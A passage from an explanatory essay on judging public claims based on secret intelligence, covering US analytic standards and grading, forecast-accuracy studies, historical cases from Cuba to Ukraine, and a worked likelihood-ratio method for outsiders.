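|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. The agencies did this in 2002 when they judged how soon Iraq would have a nuclear weapon.

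The estimate's judgment on chemical weapons shows how much the rules could change. The agencies wrote, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas and three nerve agents. Under Directive 203 they might have written:

> There is a roughly even chance that Iraq has resumed making chemical weapons. If it has, American troops could face newly made munitions in a war. This judgment is new, and we have low confidence in it. It depends mainly on satellite photographs showing trucks at about eleven suspect sites since March 2002, including a type of tanker that accompanied chemical weapons in the 1980s. We have no reliable information about production itself. The tankers could be carrying water or standing by in case of fire, and we may be seeing more trucks because we are taking more photographs. We assume that Iraq kept some chemical weapons after 1991. If it destroyed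 them, the trucks probably have an ordinary purpose. We would lower our estimate if we learned that this traffic was normal before March, and raise it if we obtained samples of newly made agent.

The agencies had all this information in October 2002, even if not every analyst did. The even odds are only illustrative, because Directive 203 contains no method for choosing a number. Analysts who were sure that Iraq was hiding weapons could have written "very likely" and still followed the rules on wording. But a reader would then have known that the conclusion depended on trucks, and could have decided how much to believe it.

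### How officials grade the reports

The Analytic Integrity and Standards Group, a unit in the Director's office, grades a random sample of reports from across the agencies each year and sends Congress a summary. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each tradecraft standard, then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third person reviews the result (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*).

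Riehle, a former American intelligence analyst, points out that the group scores every tradecraft standard except accuracy. It leaves accuracy out because graders often cannot tell whether a judgment was right. The event may still be in the future, the analyst may have hedged too much, or a government may have acted on a warning and prevented what the analyst predicted. The group has assessed accuracy separately on request, as in a 2016 review of naval intelligence.

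The group's rating scale is not public, but Tim van Gelder, who studied it in a research project at the University of Melbourne, has described it. The scale uses scores for the other standards, but for accuracy it uses the labels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These labels describe how plainly an analyst committed to a judgment, which a grader can assess without knowing what happened afterwards.

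A report can therefore receive top marks and still be wrong. Grading this way is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether analysts need more training, since even a careful analyst will sometimes be wrong. But it makes rising scores weak evidence of better intelligence. In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said the agency's reports were steadily improving against the standards. Riehle asks whether better grades mean more successful reports.

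Agencies run similar programmes of their own, some more seriously than others. In 2011 Riehle took charge of counterintelligence analysis across the Defense Department and found a grading programme that produced little useful data. He revived it, but it did not last long after he left.

### Do graders agree with each other?

If two graders give the same report very different scores, readers learn little about the report from those scores. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman tested how closely graders agree by having postgraduate students grade reports on invented intelligence problems, using a slightly simplified version of the official scale. The intelligence agencies' own research arm funded the work. The researchers used a coefficient that compares how much graders differ over the same report with how much all the scores vary. It is 1 when graders agree perfectly and near 0 when their scores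 barely distinguish one report from another. By convention, a coefficient below 0.40 indicates poor agreement.

In the first experiment, 41 students had about half an hour to study the scale before grading 27 reports, with three students to each report. Agreement was only 0.29. In the second, 36 different students first spent 45 minutes in small groups working out how to grade a practice report. Agreement was 0.61 on the ten reports that had three graders. The correlation between the students' scores and those of more experienced judges also rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

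Ten reports is a very small sample, and the plausible range for the agreement figure ran from below zero to 0.89. The experienced judges were members of the research project rather than intelligence officers. The training probably helped, but the experiment cannot show by how much. Marcoci and colleagues found that the training made a negligible difference to the reliability of one person grading alone.

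Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues ran a larger test in *Better Together* (2019). They recruited 15 people with postgraduate training in the humanities and experience marking essays, trained them for two hours, and had each grade the same 64 reports over four days. These reports also concerned invented problems, each supplied with all the information needed to solve it. A single grader's reliability was 0.37. Averaging two graders' scores raised it to 0.50, three to 0.61 and all 15 to 0.90.

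Pooling helps because one grader's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If a single grader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* independent graders has a reliability of roughly *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* at 0.366 and *k* at 15, this comes to 0.90. The researchers also found that ignoring the standard on visual material raised the reliability of three graders from 0.61 to 0.76, about as much as doubling the number of graders would have.

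The official procedure also uses three people, which is encouraging, but two of them reach a consensus through discussion and the third reviews it. The researchers instead averaged separate scores, and left open whether discussion works better. Real intelligence problems are messier than invented ones, though professional graders have more practice.

Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the graders share. If all fifteen reward headings, for example, they will agree closely about which reports have the best headings, whatever the quality of the analysis. Some of the graders complained that the scale encouraged "box-ticking". One thought it gave too much credit for "just putting headings and separating information", and another noticed that a report could score very well without answering the question. A grader could also take off more marks for a badly explained probability than for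 one that was not explained at all.

### Techniques meant to reduce bias

Directive 203 also requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that expose and reduce bias. Agencies teach a set of these, known as structured analytic techniques. In one, an analyst lists rival explanations and marks which evidence counts against each. This might have helped the analysts who interpreted the photographs of trucks.

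The evidence that such techniques work is thin. Marcoci and colleagues summarize a 2017 review by Stephen Coulthart of twelve techniques from an official handbook. Researchers had studied only six of the twelve, and only three had credible studies supporting them. One of those three had consistently worked in experiments. Marcoci and colleagues also cite another group of researchers, who warned that a technique meant to reduce overconfidence might make analysts underconfident, and that breaking a problem into many small judgments creates more chances to make a mistake.

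Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that respected insiders set the profession's standards largely through common sense, without testing them. They also offer the hypothesis that current practice may be making analysis worse. Their stronger point is that agencies adopted methods for testing beliefs without first testing the methods.

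### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The agencies had an early chance to apply the new rules in November 2007, five months after the first version of Directive 203, when they completed an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. In 2005 they had stated with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. They now judged "with high confidence" that it had halted its weapons programme in autumn 2003, and had moderate confidence that it had not restarted the programme by mid-2007.

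The government published the key judgments that December. They included a guide to the probability terms and a table comparing the new judgments with those of 2005. They also showed that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered Iran's entire weapons programme. The CIA had left this kind of information out of its 2002 white paper. Admirers also praised the analysts for reversing a high-confidence judgment even though the new one was awkward for a president who was warning about Iran.

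Critics objected to the estimate's emphasis. It opened with the halt, and a footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant designing a weapon and enriching uranium in secret. Iran was still enriching uranium at sites it had declared, and obtaining enough enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Many people who read only the first sentence or the headlines concluded that the danger had passed. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, accused intelligence officials of trying to make policy. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that he would have presented the programme differently if he could do it again.

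The estimate's main judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of any after 2009. But one estimate is not enough to show that the new rules made analysts more accurate, especially since the agencies had also obtained new intelligence. The analysts also misled many readers by what they put first, even though they had defined their terms and stated their confidence.

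### An insider's account

Thomas Fingar chaired the National Intelligence Council when it produced the Iran estimate. From 2005 to 2008 he was also the Director's first deputy for analysis, responsible for carrying out the reforms. In *From Mandate to Results*, Fingar (2024) doubts the claim that persuaded Congress to act, that bad intelligence had caused bad policy. He calls the 2002 estimate flawed, but thinks blaming analysts was partly a convenient way to redirect anger about the administration's decisions.

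An email written before the invasion supports him. The American official who had met Curveball raised doubts about him with the CIA, and the deputy chief of its Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said or didn't say". He added that they still owed somebody "a sentence or two of warning". Rules about describing sources might have made that warning compulsory, but they could not have made anyone act on it. Riehle gives an example from 1990, when the agencies correctly predicted in a well-argued estimate that Yugoslavia would break up violently, but had little effect on American policy.

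Fingar also thinks most of the tradecraft standards repackaged what good analysts already did. He places more value on the changes that helped analysts work together. New analysts from different agencies trained together, though one of the largest agencies resisted strongly. His staff built a shared online workspace and a catalogue that let analysts find out that a report existed even if they were not allowed to read it. These changes addressed a weakness in the work on Iraq, where the main rocket analysts said they had never seen the measurements of the Nasser 81. Other projects, including regular meetings between senior analysts and journalists, ended soon after he left.

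One of Fingar's decisions made the reforms harder to judge from outside. The Act required an annual report to Congress on the quality of analysis, and his office combined the results for all the agencies to prevent "invidious comparisons". Each agency privately received its own results. This probably made agencies more willing to cooperate, but legislators could not tell from the report which agency was doing badly.

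Fingar believes that analysis improved, and recalls President Bush telling him that he had restored the president's confidence in it. But Fingar is assessing his own work. Bush's officials were also confident in 2002, so a president's confidence is a poor measure of accuracy.

### The dismissals of 2025

In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council found no coordination between Venezuela's government and a criminal gang, Tren de Aragua. This contradicted the Trump administration, which had said that Venezuela's government was directing the gang and used this claim to justify deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law. The public learned of the council's assessment when the US government released a declassified memo in response to a records request.

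A week after the release, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years' experience. According to AP, her office said they had opposed Trump but gave no examples. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reports that a spokesperson confirmed the dismissals and described them as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

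New administrations often replace senior officials, and the timing does not prove that the assessment was the reason. But Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that without evidence to justify the dismissals, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the President. Even if Gabbard had another motive, an analyst would have good reason to worry about recording an unwelcome judgment.

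Directive 203 offers little protection against this. It forbids analysts to shape their work to suit a policy, and it provides an ombuds to hear their complaints in confidence. But the ombuds works in the Director's office and can only investigate, mediate and recommend, not reverse a dismissal. These arrangements might help an analyst whose manager distorts a report, but they are much less useful to an analyst in conflict with the Director.

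Gabbard and her successor also cut the office sharply. It had about 2,000 employees in January 2025 and little more than half that by July 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. About 20 people had left the council or been removed, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe, and the official who oversaw it was on administrative leave. Lillis, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Trump's new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*, quote an American official who called the council "severely understaffed". They also report broad agreement in both parties that the Director's office had grown too large, and many of the people it lost returned to their home agencies. So the overall cuts are not good evidence of an attack on dissent, but the losses at the council are more worrying.

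The CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025 and has recently resumed on some, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*. A CIA spokesperson said the agency "participates fully". An official in the Director's office denied that the council was producing much less than usual, according to Radar Online's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026). If Reuters is right, policymakers have had fewer documents in which agencies must record their disagreements. Readers of the 2002 estimate could learn of the dispute over the tubes because the agencies had to write the estimate together.

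Jay Clayton, who became Director in July 2026, has begun to reverse some of the cuts. By November he was asking some former staff to return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). They may be hard to persuade. The office relies heavily on officers borrowed from other agencies, and Lillis and colleagues found that analysts had come to avoid postings there, which they used to want.

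## How often have claims based on secret intelligence turned out to be true?

Iraq is a single case, remembered because the agencies got it so badly wrong, so it can't show how often secret intelligence is right. A writer at Good Authority, a political science website, complains that scholars, journalists and politicians concentrate on big, unrepresentative failures such as Pearl Harbor. Successes attract less attention. Riehle quotes John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director before the Iraq war, as saying that they are "woven into successful policies in invisible ways". His example was Libya's agreement to give up its weapons programmes, which looked like a victory for diplomats but followed six months of intensive intelligence work.

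Officials make intelligence public when they want a vote, an ally's help or support for a strike, and they tend to choose the reports that help them. Their public claims therefore aren't a random sample of their intelligence. Suppose an agency's reports are accurate on average, but some exaggerate a danger and others understate it. An official who picks the most alarming reports will pick a disproportionate number of exaggerations, so public claims could be much less reliable than the agency's work as a whole. Some claims are also easier to check than others. Investigators could search Iraq for weapons because an army had conquered it, but a false claim that leads to no action may never be exposed.

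### Early attempts to keep score

In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee ordered a review of 36 of its own assessments of Communist intentions, all written since January 1947. According to Riehle, the reviewers judged that events had proved 25 of them correct and three wrong. They classed the other eight as "not yet proved incorrect". That makes 69 per cent correct, or 89 per cent excluding the eight undecided cases. All three errors concerned China, where Britain intercepted few messages and, the reviewers admitted, did not understand how the Communist leaders thought.

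This score did not reassure the reviewers much. The committee had completely missed the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. Such failures are hard to count in a tally of written judgments, because there is no written warning to score. The reviewers also conceded that the committee had sometimes expressed itself "somewhat equivocally", which left it a wide margin of error.

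The CIA began similar reviews in 1955 and never produced an overall success rate. Abbot Smith, a senior official who had tried to calculate one, wrote in 1969 that it had "proved to be impossible". Vague wording was one obstacle, and it still is. In the 2016 review of American naval intelligence, graders found that 87 per cent of the wider intelligence community's predictions were accurate, compared with about 56 per cent of the Navy's. But they labelled 45 per cent of all the judgments "unclear".

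### The Canadian forecasts

Canadian researchers could measure the accuracy of intelligence forecasts because some Canadian analysts had recorded numerical probabilities. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave most of their forecasts a probability, from 0 to 10 out of 10, in the internal versions of their reports. The officials who received the finished reports saw only words. Two outside experts determined what had happened.

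In one forecast, an analyst saw a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. A Brier score measures the error in such a forecast as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This forecast scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if neither country decided on war and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if either did. Lower scores are better, and answering "50 per cent" to every question always scores 0.25.

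The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, and 94 per cent of their forecasts fell on the right side of even odds. Since an average score depends partly on how predictable the events were, Mandel and Barnes also split it into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The analysts would have scored 0.240 if they had known only how often the events happened overall and had given that probability every time. Discrimination, their ability to separate events that happened from events that did not, improved the score by 0.182. That is 76 per cent of 0.240, which is what Mandel and Barnes mean when they write that the forecasts explained 76 per cent of the variance in outcomes. The 0.016 is a penalty for imperfect calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen.

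That penalty came mainly from underconfidence. Correcting for it would mean changing the analysts' forecasts of 75 per cent to 90 per cent, and their forecasts of 25 per cent to 10 per cent. They were most cautious about hard questions and those that mattered most to policymakers. American agencies were overconfident about Iraq in 2002, on a question that was both hard and important.

Mandel and Barnes left out about 16 per cent of the forecasts because the wording was too vague to convert into a number. This could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, but treating all the vague forecasts as 50 per cent would have raised the average error score only to 0.097.

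### Were the questions easy?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had previously found that political experts were overconfident, and that even the best experts' forecasts explained only about 20 per cent of the variance in outcomes. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned against comparing that result with the Canadian one. Tetlock's experts had forecast anonymously, often five years or more ahead, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend their forecasts to their managers, and 96 per cent of those forecasts covered less than a year. Brier scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. A forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, can get a better score than a more skilful one in St. Louis. More than half of the Canadian forecasts had near-perfect scores of 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. Experts had rated the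 questions' difficulty, but only in hindsight.

Tetlock and Mellers also objected that a Brier score does not reflect how serious an error is, remarking that analysts who "were only wrong once and missed World War III" should not expect applause. If an agency gave a 10 per cent chance to each of 100 events and only one happened, its average score would be 0.018, far better than the Canadians', even if that event was a war.

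In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes responded to the objection that the questions were easy by studying a larger set of 3,622 Canadian forecasts. They found that the key judgments were as accurate as the rest. Forecasts made with near certainty, presumably on the easiest questions, were no better calibrated than the others and discriminated less well between events that happened and events that didn't. These results weaken the objection, but they don't show how the same analysts would have done on Tetlock's questions. Mandel and Barnes could not score 1,609 of the forecasts (44 per cent), more than in the earlier set, and they recommended that analysts avoid imprecise language.

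*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this Canadian research and found that forecasts lost a substantial part of their accuracy when readers had to decide for themselves what a word such as "likely" meant.

The American results look worse but are harder to interpret. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner asked five analysts to read secret intelligence reports and estimate what probability each report implied for particular events. The implied forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.252, no better than answering "50 per cent" every time. A prediction market on a classified network, where analysts bet on the same events, had a better score of 0.188. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, Mandel (2019) pointed out that the five readers had given their own forecasts before they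 opened the reports. The more accurate a reader's own forecasts were, the more accurate the reports seemed to be, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. The reports' score may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill more than the accuracy of the reports.

It is also unclear how much secret information helps analysts make accurate forecasts. Tetlock and Mellers led a group that recruited members of the public for a forecasting tournament, and the best teams scored about as well as the Canadian analysts over similar periods. The two groups answered different questions, so this comparison has the weakness that Tetlock and Mellers complained about. Still, it is a reason not to assume that good scores come from secret sources.

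All these researchers studied routine forecasts written for officials, such as a forecast that two countries would probably stay at peace, rather than claims made to win public support for a war. Most of the forecasts also concerned events that outsiders could later observe, whereas the main question about Iraq was what it was hiding at the time.

### Who wanted the bomb?

The closest systematic test of claims about hidden weapons looked at American intelligence estimates of which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, found 199 judgments from 1957 to 1966 that were clear enough to test. The agencies were right in 156 cases, or 78 per cent, according to figures in his *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. They were right less often when they judged that a country was seeking the bomb or would do so (57 of 83 cases, or 69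 per cent) than when they judged that it was not (85 per cent).

The agencies' accuracy improved sharply over time, which these averages don't show. In 1957 and 1958 only 14 of their 32 alarms were correct, but from 1960 to 1966 they got 43 out of 51 right. When they were certain that a country wanted or would want the bomb, they were right 6 times out of 14 in the earlier period and 29 times out of 31 in the later one. Somebody reading a confident estimate in 1958 could not have known that similarly worded estimates would be much more reliable five years later.

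Miller thinks the agencies improved because they learned from their early failures. He gives less credit to new spy satellites, because they mostly photographed other countries and a photograph of a reactor doesn't show what a government intends to do with it. Many of the false alarms concerned friendly countries such as Canada, Sweden and West Germany, and the agencies were usually forecasting up to ten years ahead, so one can't simply apply the 69 per cent figure to a claim that a hostile dictator has weapons now.

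The answer also depends on how researchers score intelligence claims. According to a calculation published by Good Authority, British and American estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons technology were right well over 90 per cent of the time, while those of continental European agencies were wrong in half the cases.

### Officials are less cautious than their analysts

The public usually hears about intelligence from officials rather than from the analysts who wrote it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty countries, most of them studying at advanced military colleges. They estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they put the chance at 90 per cent, the statement was true only 57 per cent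 of the time. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.280, compared with the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 per cent" to everything.

They also tended to overestimate the chance that a statement Friedman gave them was true. He asked some of them for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and asked others for the chance of the reverse. The two answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such questions the average total was 110. Friedman suggests that something similar may have happened with Iraq's aluminium tubes, because analysts who ask only whether a country is building a bomb may give too little thought to whether the tubes are for rockets.

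The officials answered a survey quickly and alone, and Friedman presents the results as a measure of their intuitions rather than their considered work. Even a two-minute warning about overconfidence improved their scores from 0.291 to 0.274. The Canadian analysts had time, colleagues and managers who checked their drafts, and they ended up underconfident. This difference matters when an official explains a secret report on television, because she can express more certainty than the analysts intended.

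### Five claims made in public

Nobody appears to have scored public arguments for action in the same systematic way. Individual cases are the main evidence, and these five are among the best known apart from Iraq:

| Case | Claim | Evidence the public saw | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, October 1962 | The Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles on the island | Aerial photographs of the launch sites | True |
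| Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964 | North Vietnamese boats attacked two American destroyers on 4 August | Official accounts of what the ships had reported | False |
| Al-Shifa factory, Sudan, August 1998 | The factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and made an ingredient of VX, a nerve agent | Officials' description of a soil sample | Never confirmed, and probably false |
| American surveillance, 2013 | Two secret programmes had helped to stop 54 terrorist plots | Four cases | Greatly overstated for one programme, better supported for the other |
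| Ukraine, winter of 2021–22 | Russia was preparing a large-scale invasion | Satellite photographs, troop numbers and descriptions of Russian plans | True |

A month before American intelligence agencies correctly reported Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, they had wrongly considered such a deployment unlikely. In their September 1962 estimate, part of which Sherman Kent quotes in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, they thought the Soviet Union might be tempted to add more "offensive" weapons, such as light bombers and submarines. On 14 October, an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile launch sites. Analysts could recognize them partly because a Soviet officer, Oleg Penkovsky, had given the West technical manuals for the missiles.

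Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, showed the Security Council photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba on 25 October 1962, and Colin Powell followed his example in 2003. But the missiles on launch sites in Stevenson's photographs were much harder to explain innocently than the trucks in Powell's. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed three days later to take the missiles home, and the Americans watched from ships and aircraft as they left. But the Americans had underestimated how many Soviet troops were in Cuba and didn't know that short-range nuclear weapons were there too. Those errors could have been catastrophic if President Kennedy had chosen to invade.

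President Lyndon Johnson left almost no time for anyone to check the reports of a second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin. North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, on 2 August. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack, in darkness and bad weather. Within hours the American commander at the scene, John Herrick, warned that many of the radar contacts and torpedo reports looked doubtful and recommended a full review before any further action. Johnson ordered air strikes that day. On 7 August Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia, with two votes against in the Senate and none in the House.

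When senators asked again in 1968 whether North Vietnam had attacked American ships on 4 August 1964, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cited intercepted North Vietnamese messages as proof. An internal history by Robert Hanyok, which the National Security Agency (NSA) released in 2005, concluded that no attack had taken place that day and that the agency had left most of the relevant intercepts out of its reports. The United States had also secretly supported South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast, which made the first attack look less unprovoked than the administration claimed.

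The case against the Sudanese factory depended heavily on one soil sample. The United States destroyed the factory with cruise missiles on 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in Africa. Officials said that soil collected secretly near the site contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. They also suggested at first that the factory made no medicines, though it supplied a large share of Sudan's. They had not known who owned it. Chemists working for the owner later tested samples from the ruins and found no trace of the chemical, but the owner had an interest in that result. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, which the United States opposed. President Clinton and his advisers continued to defend the decision, but the 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

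### The 54 plots

The surveillance claim is unusual because outsiders with clearances checked it while the policy was still in dispute. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting the telephone records of most Americans. General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, answered that its surveillance had helped to prevent more than 50 "potential terrorist events", and officials later put the number at 54. They gave the full list to Congress in secret and described only four cases in public. On 24 July the House voted 217 to 205 against a proposal to end the collection of phone records.

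The figure of 54 combined cases from two NSA programmes, one that collected phone records in bulk and another that read the communications of foreigners abroad. By Alexander's own account, only 42 of the cases were plots, and most of the rest involved people who had given terrorists money or other help. In October he conceded to Senator Patrick Leahy that only 13 of the 54 had any connection to the United States, and that the phone records had been decisive in perhaps one or two.

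The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent government agency whose members could read the secret files. In January 2014 it reported that it could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group but was not planning an attack. That July the board reached a much more favourable view of the programme aimed at foreigners. The government therefore had real successes to cite, but it had used them to defend phone-record collection that had contributed very little.

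### Why some allies doubted the warnings about Ukraine

In late 2021 the American and British governments began to publish intelligence on Russia's plans much faster than usual. They described troop numbers, a plot to install a pro-Russian government in Kyiv and possible pretexts for war. Outsiders could check the troop numbers because commercial satellite companies sold pictures of the Russian camps and people posted videos of trains loaded with tanks.

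French and German officials mostly accepted that the troops were there but doubted that President Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that the Americans had been right, and that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost when Russia had other options. The French were largely right about the cost, but they assumed that Putin saw it too. Some allies were also reluctant, because of Iraq, to accept another American warning whose sources they could not examine. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also played down the danger in public, partly because he feared panic and economic damage.

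On 3 February 2022 the US State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, said that Russia was preparing to film a fake Ukrainian attack as an excuse for war. When a reporter asked for proof, Price replied in effect that his own statement was the declassified information. The film never appeared in the form he had described, perhaps because the announcement spoiled the plan or perhaps because the report was wrong. Russia invaded three weeks later, so the main warning of an invasion was correct, but we still can't tell whether the report about the film was. Many American officials also wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

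### What separated the hits from the misses?

In both of the clear successes, several kinds of evidence supported the claim, and people outside the government could see some of it. The strikes on North Vietnam and Sudan relied on much narrower evidence. In both cases, someone inside the government had doubts that the public did not hear. State Department analysts, for example, had questioned the case against the factory. The time taken to examine the evidence also mattered. Kennedy and his advisers spent six days on the photographs before he spoke to the public, while Johnson acted on the day of the supposed attack.

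A more familiar explanation, the distinction between "puzzles" and "mysteries", doesn't fit these cases well. Riehle cites it from Gregory Treverton, an intelligence scholar. Puzzles have a definite answer that somebody could check, so they should be easier than mysteries, such as what a leader will decide. But the American government was probably wrong about two puzzles, whether boats attacked a ship and whether a factory made a chemical, and it was right about Putin's intentions, which were much more of a mystery.

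Governments may also publish more when their evidence is good, because strong evidence is easier to show. Kennedy had a photograph of the missiles, while Johnson had no comparable picture because the attack he reported never happened. The two true claims may therefore have come with more public evidence because they were true.

Five cases are too few to test any of these explanations, because the cases differ from one another in more than five ways. They are also famous, so the selection problem applies here too. Even if they were a random sample, two clearly true claims out of five would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 85 per cent for the long-run share of claims that are true. Counting the surveillance claim as half true would not narrow that range much.

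## How should someone who cannot see the evidence weigh the claim?

The record of past claims is too thin for an outsider to estimate how likely the next one is to be true. She can still judge how much an official's claim should change her mind by asking how likely he would have been to make the same claim if the threat did not exist.

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio. For an official's claim about a threat, this is the probability that he would make the claim if the threat were real, divided by the probability that he would make it if the threat were not real. If he would be equally likely to make the claim either way, the ratio is 1 and the claim should not change a listener's opinion.

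### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that a country has secret weapons. A careful official would announce such weapons 90 per cent of the time if they existed and 10 per cent of the time if they did not. Out of 100 countries like this one, 30 would have weapons, and he would accuse 27 of them. He would also accuse 7 of the 70 countries without them. So 27 of his 34 accusations would be true, and a listener who hears one should raise her estimate to about 79 per cent.

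A less careful official would announce real weapons just as often but also accuse half of the innocent countries. He would make 27 true accusations and 35 false ones, so his claim should raise her estimate to only about 44 per cent.

The two officials would be equally likely to know about a real threat. They differ only in how often they raise false alarms, and an official can raise one without lying. Curveball described mobile laboratories that did not exist, and the analysts who believed him would have reported them whether or not Iraq had built any.

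For evidence that arrives in stages, it is easier to work with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the listener has heard the less careful official, whose ratio is 1.8, and now puts the probability at 44 per cent, or odds of about 0.77. An allied government then makes the same accusation. If she treats it as independent evidence of the same quality, she multiplies the odds by 1.8 again and reaches about 58 per cent. But if the ally was only repeating the first official's report, she has counted one source twice and should have stayed at 44 per cent. Before the Iraq war, governments that shared intelligence often hid who had supplied it, so even analysts with clearances could make this mistake.

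Suppose inspectors search the country and find nothing. They would find nothing 40 per cent of the time if the weapons were there and 95 per cent of the time if they were not. The second figure is below 100 because inspectors occasionally mistake something harmless for a weapon. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, so her estimate falls from 44 per cent to about 25. If the weapons were so easy to hide that inspectors would miss them 90 per cent of the time, her estimate would fall only to about 42. The UN inspectors' empty searches in Iraq counted more heavily against a nuclear programme than against hidden anthrax because anthrax is easier to hide.

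A real listener has to guess all these figures. Past accuracy scores are a poor guide to how often officials raise false alarms in public, because officials choose which reports to announce. The result also depends on where she starts, since someone who began at 5 per cent would reach only about 32 per cent after hearing the careful official's claim. She should therefore treat the result as a rough range. But by working through the figures she learns which guess matters most, and she has to decide before a search how much finding nothing would change her mind.

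### When is the probability high enough to act?

The listener may support action against a threat she thinks is probably not real, or oppose action against one that probably is. It depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *C* be the cost of acting needlessly, and *L* the loss from failing to act against a real threat, counting only harm that the action would have prevented. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*C* and the expected cost of not acting is *pL*. Acting is the better choice when

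*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a needless war would do 100 units of harm and a war against a real threat would prevent 100. The threshold for supporting war is then 50 per cent. A listener whose estimate is 44 per cent should oppose the war, but if she counted the same source twice and reached 58, she would support it. A precaution such as vaccinating soldiers might do 5 units of harm if there is no threat and prevent 45 if there is, so its threshold is 10 per cent. She should support that even after the empty search has lowered her estimate to 25.

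She can therefore reject a war without calling the official a liar, and still support some other action. A reversible precaution has a low *C* partly because the government can stop it if the evidence turns out to be bad. It may also give the government time to gather more evidence, a benefit the formula leaves out because it treats the decision as a single choice made now. Waiting has drawbacks too, as Hans Blix found when he asked for more months of inspections while an army stood ready on Iraq's borders.

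An official can lower the threshold by describing a worse disaster. If *L* is a thousand times *C*, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and almost any accusation will pass it. So a listener should examine the official's claims about the disaster as carefully as those about its probability, and ask whether the proposed action would prevent it. American agencies, for example, judged that an invasion would make an Iraqi attack more likely, which reduced the harm the war could be expected to prevent.

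### Questions an outsider can ask

The historical cases suggest five questions that an official can usually answer without identifying a source. Good answers give the listener reason to think the official seldom raises false alarms.

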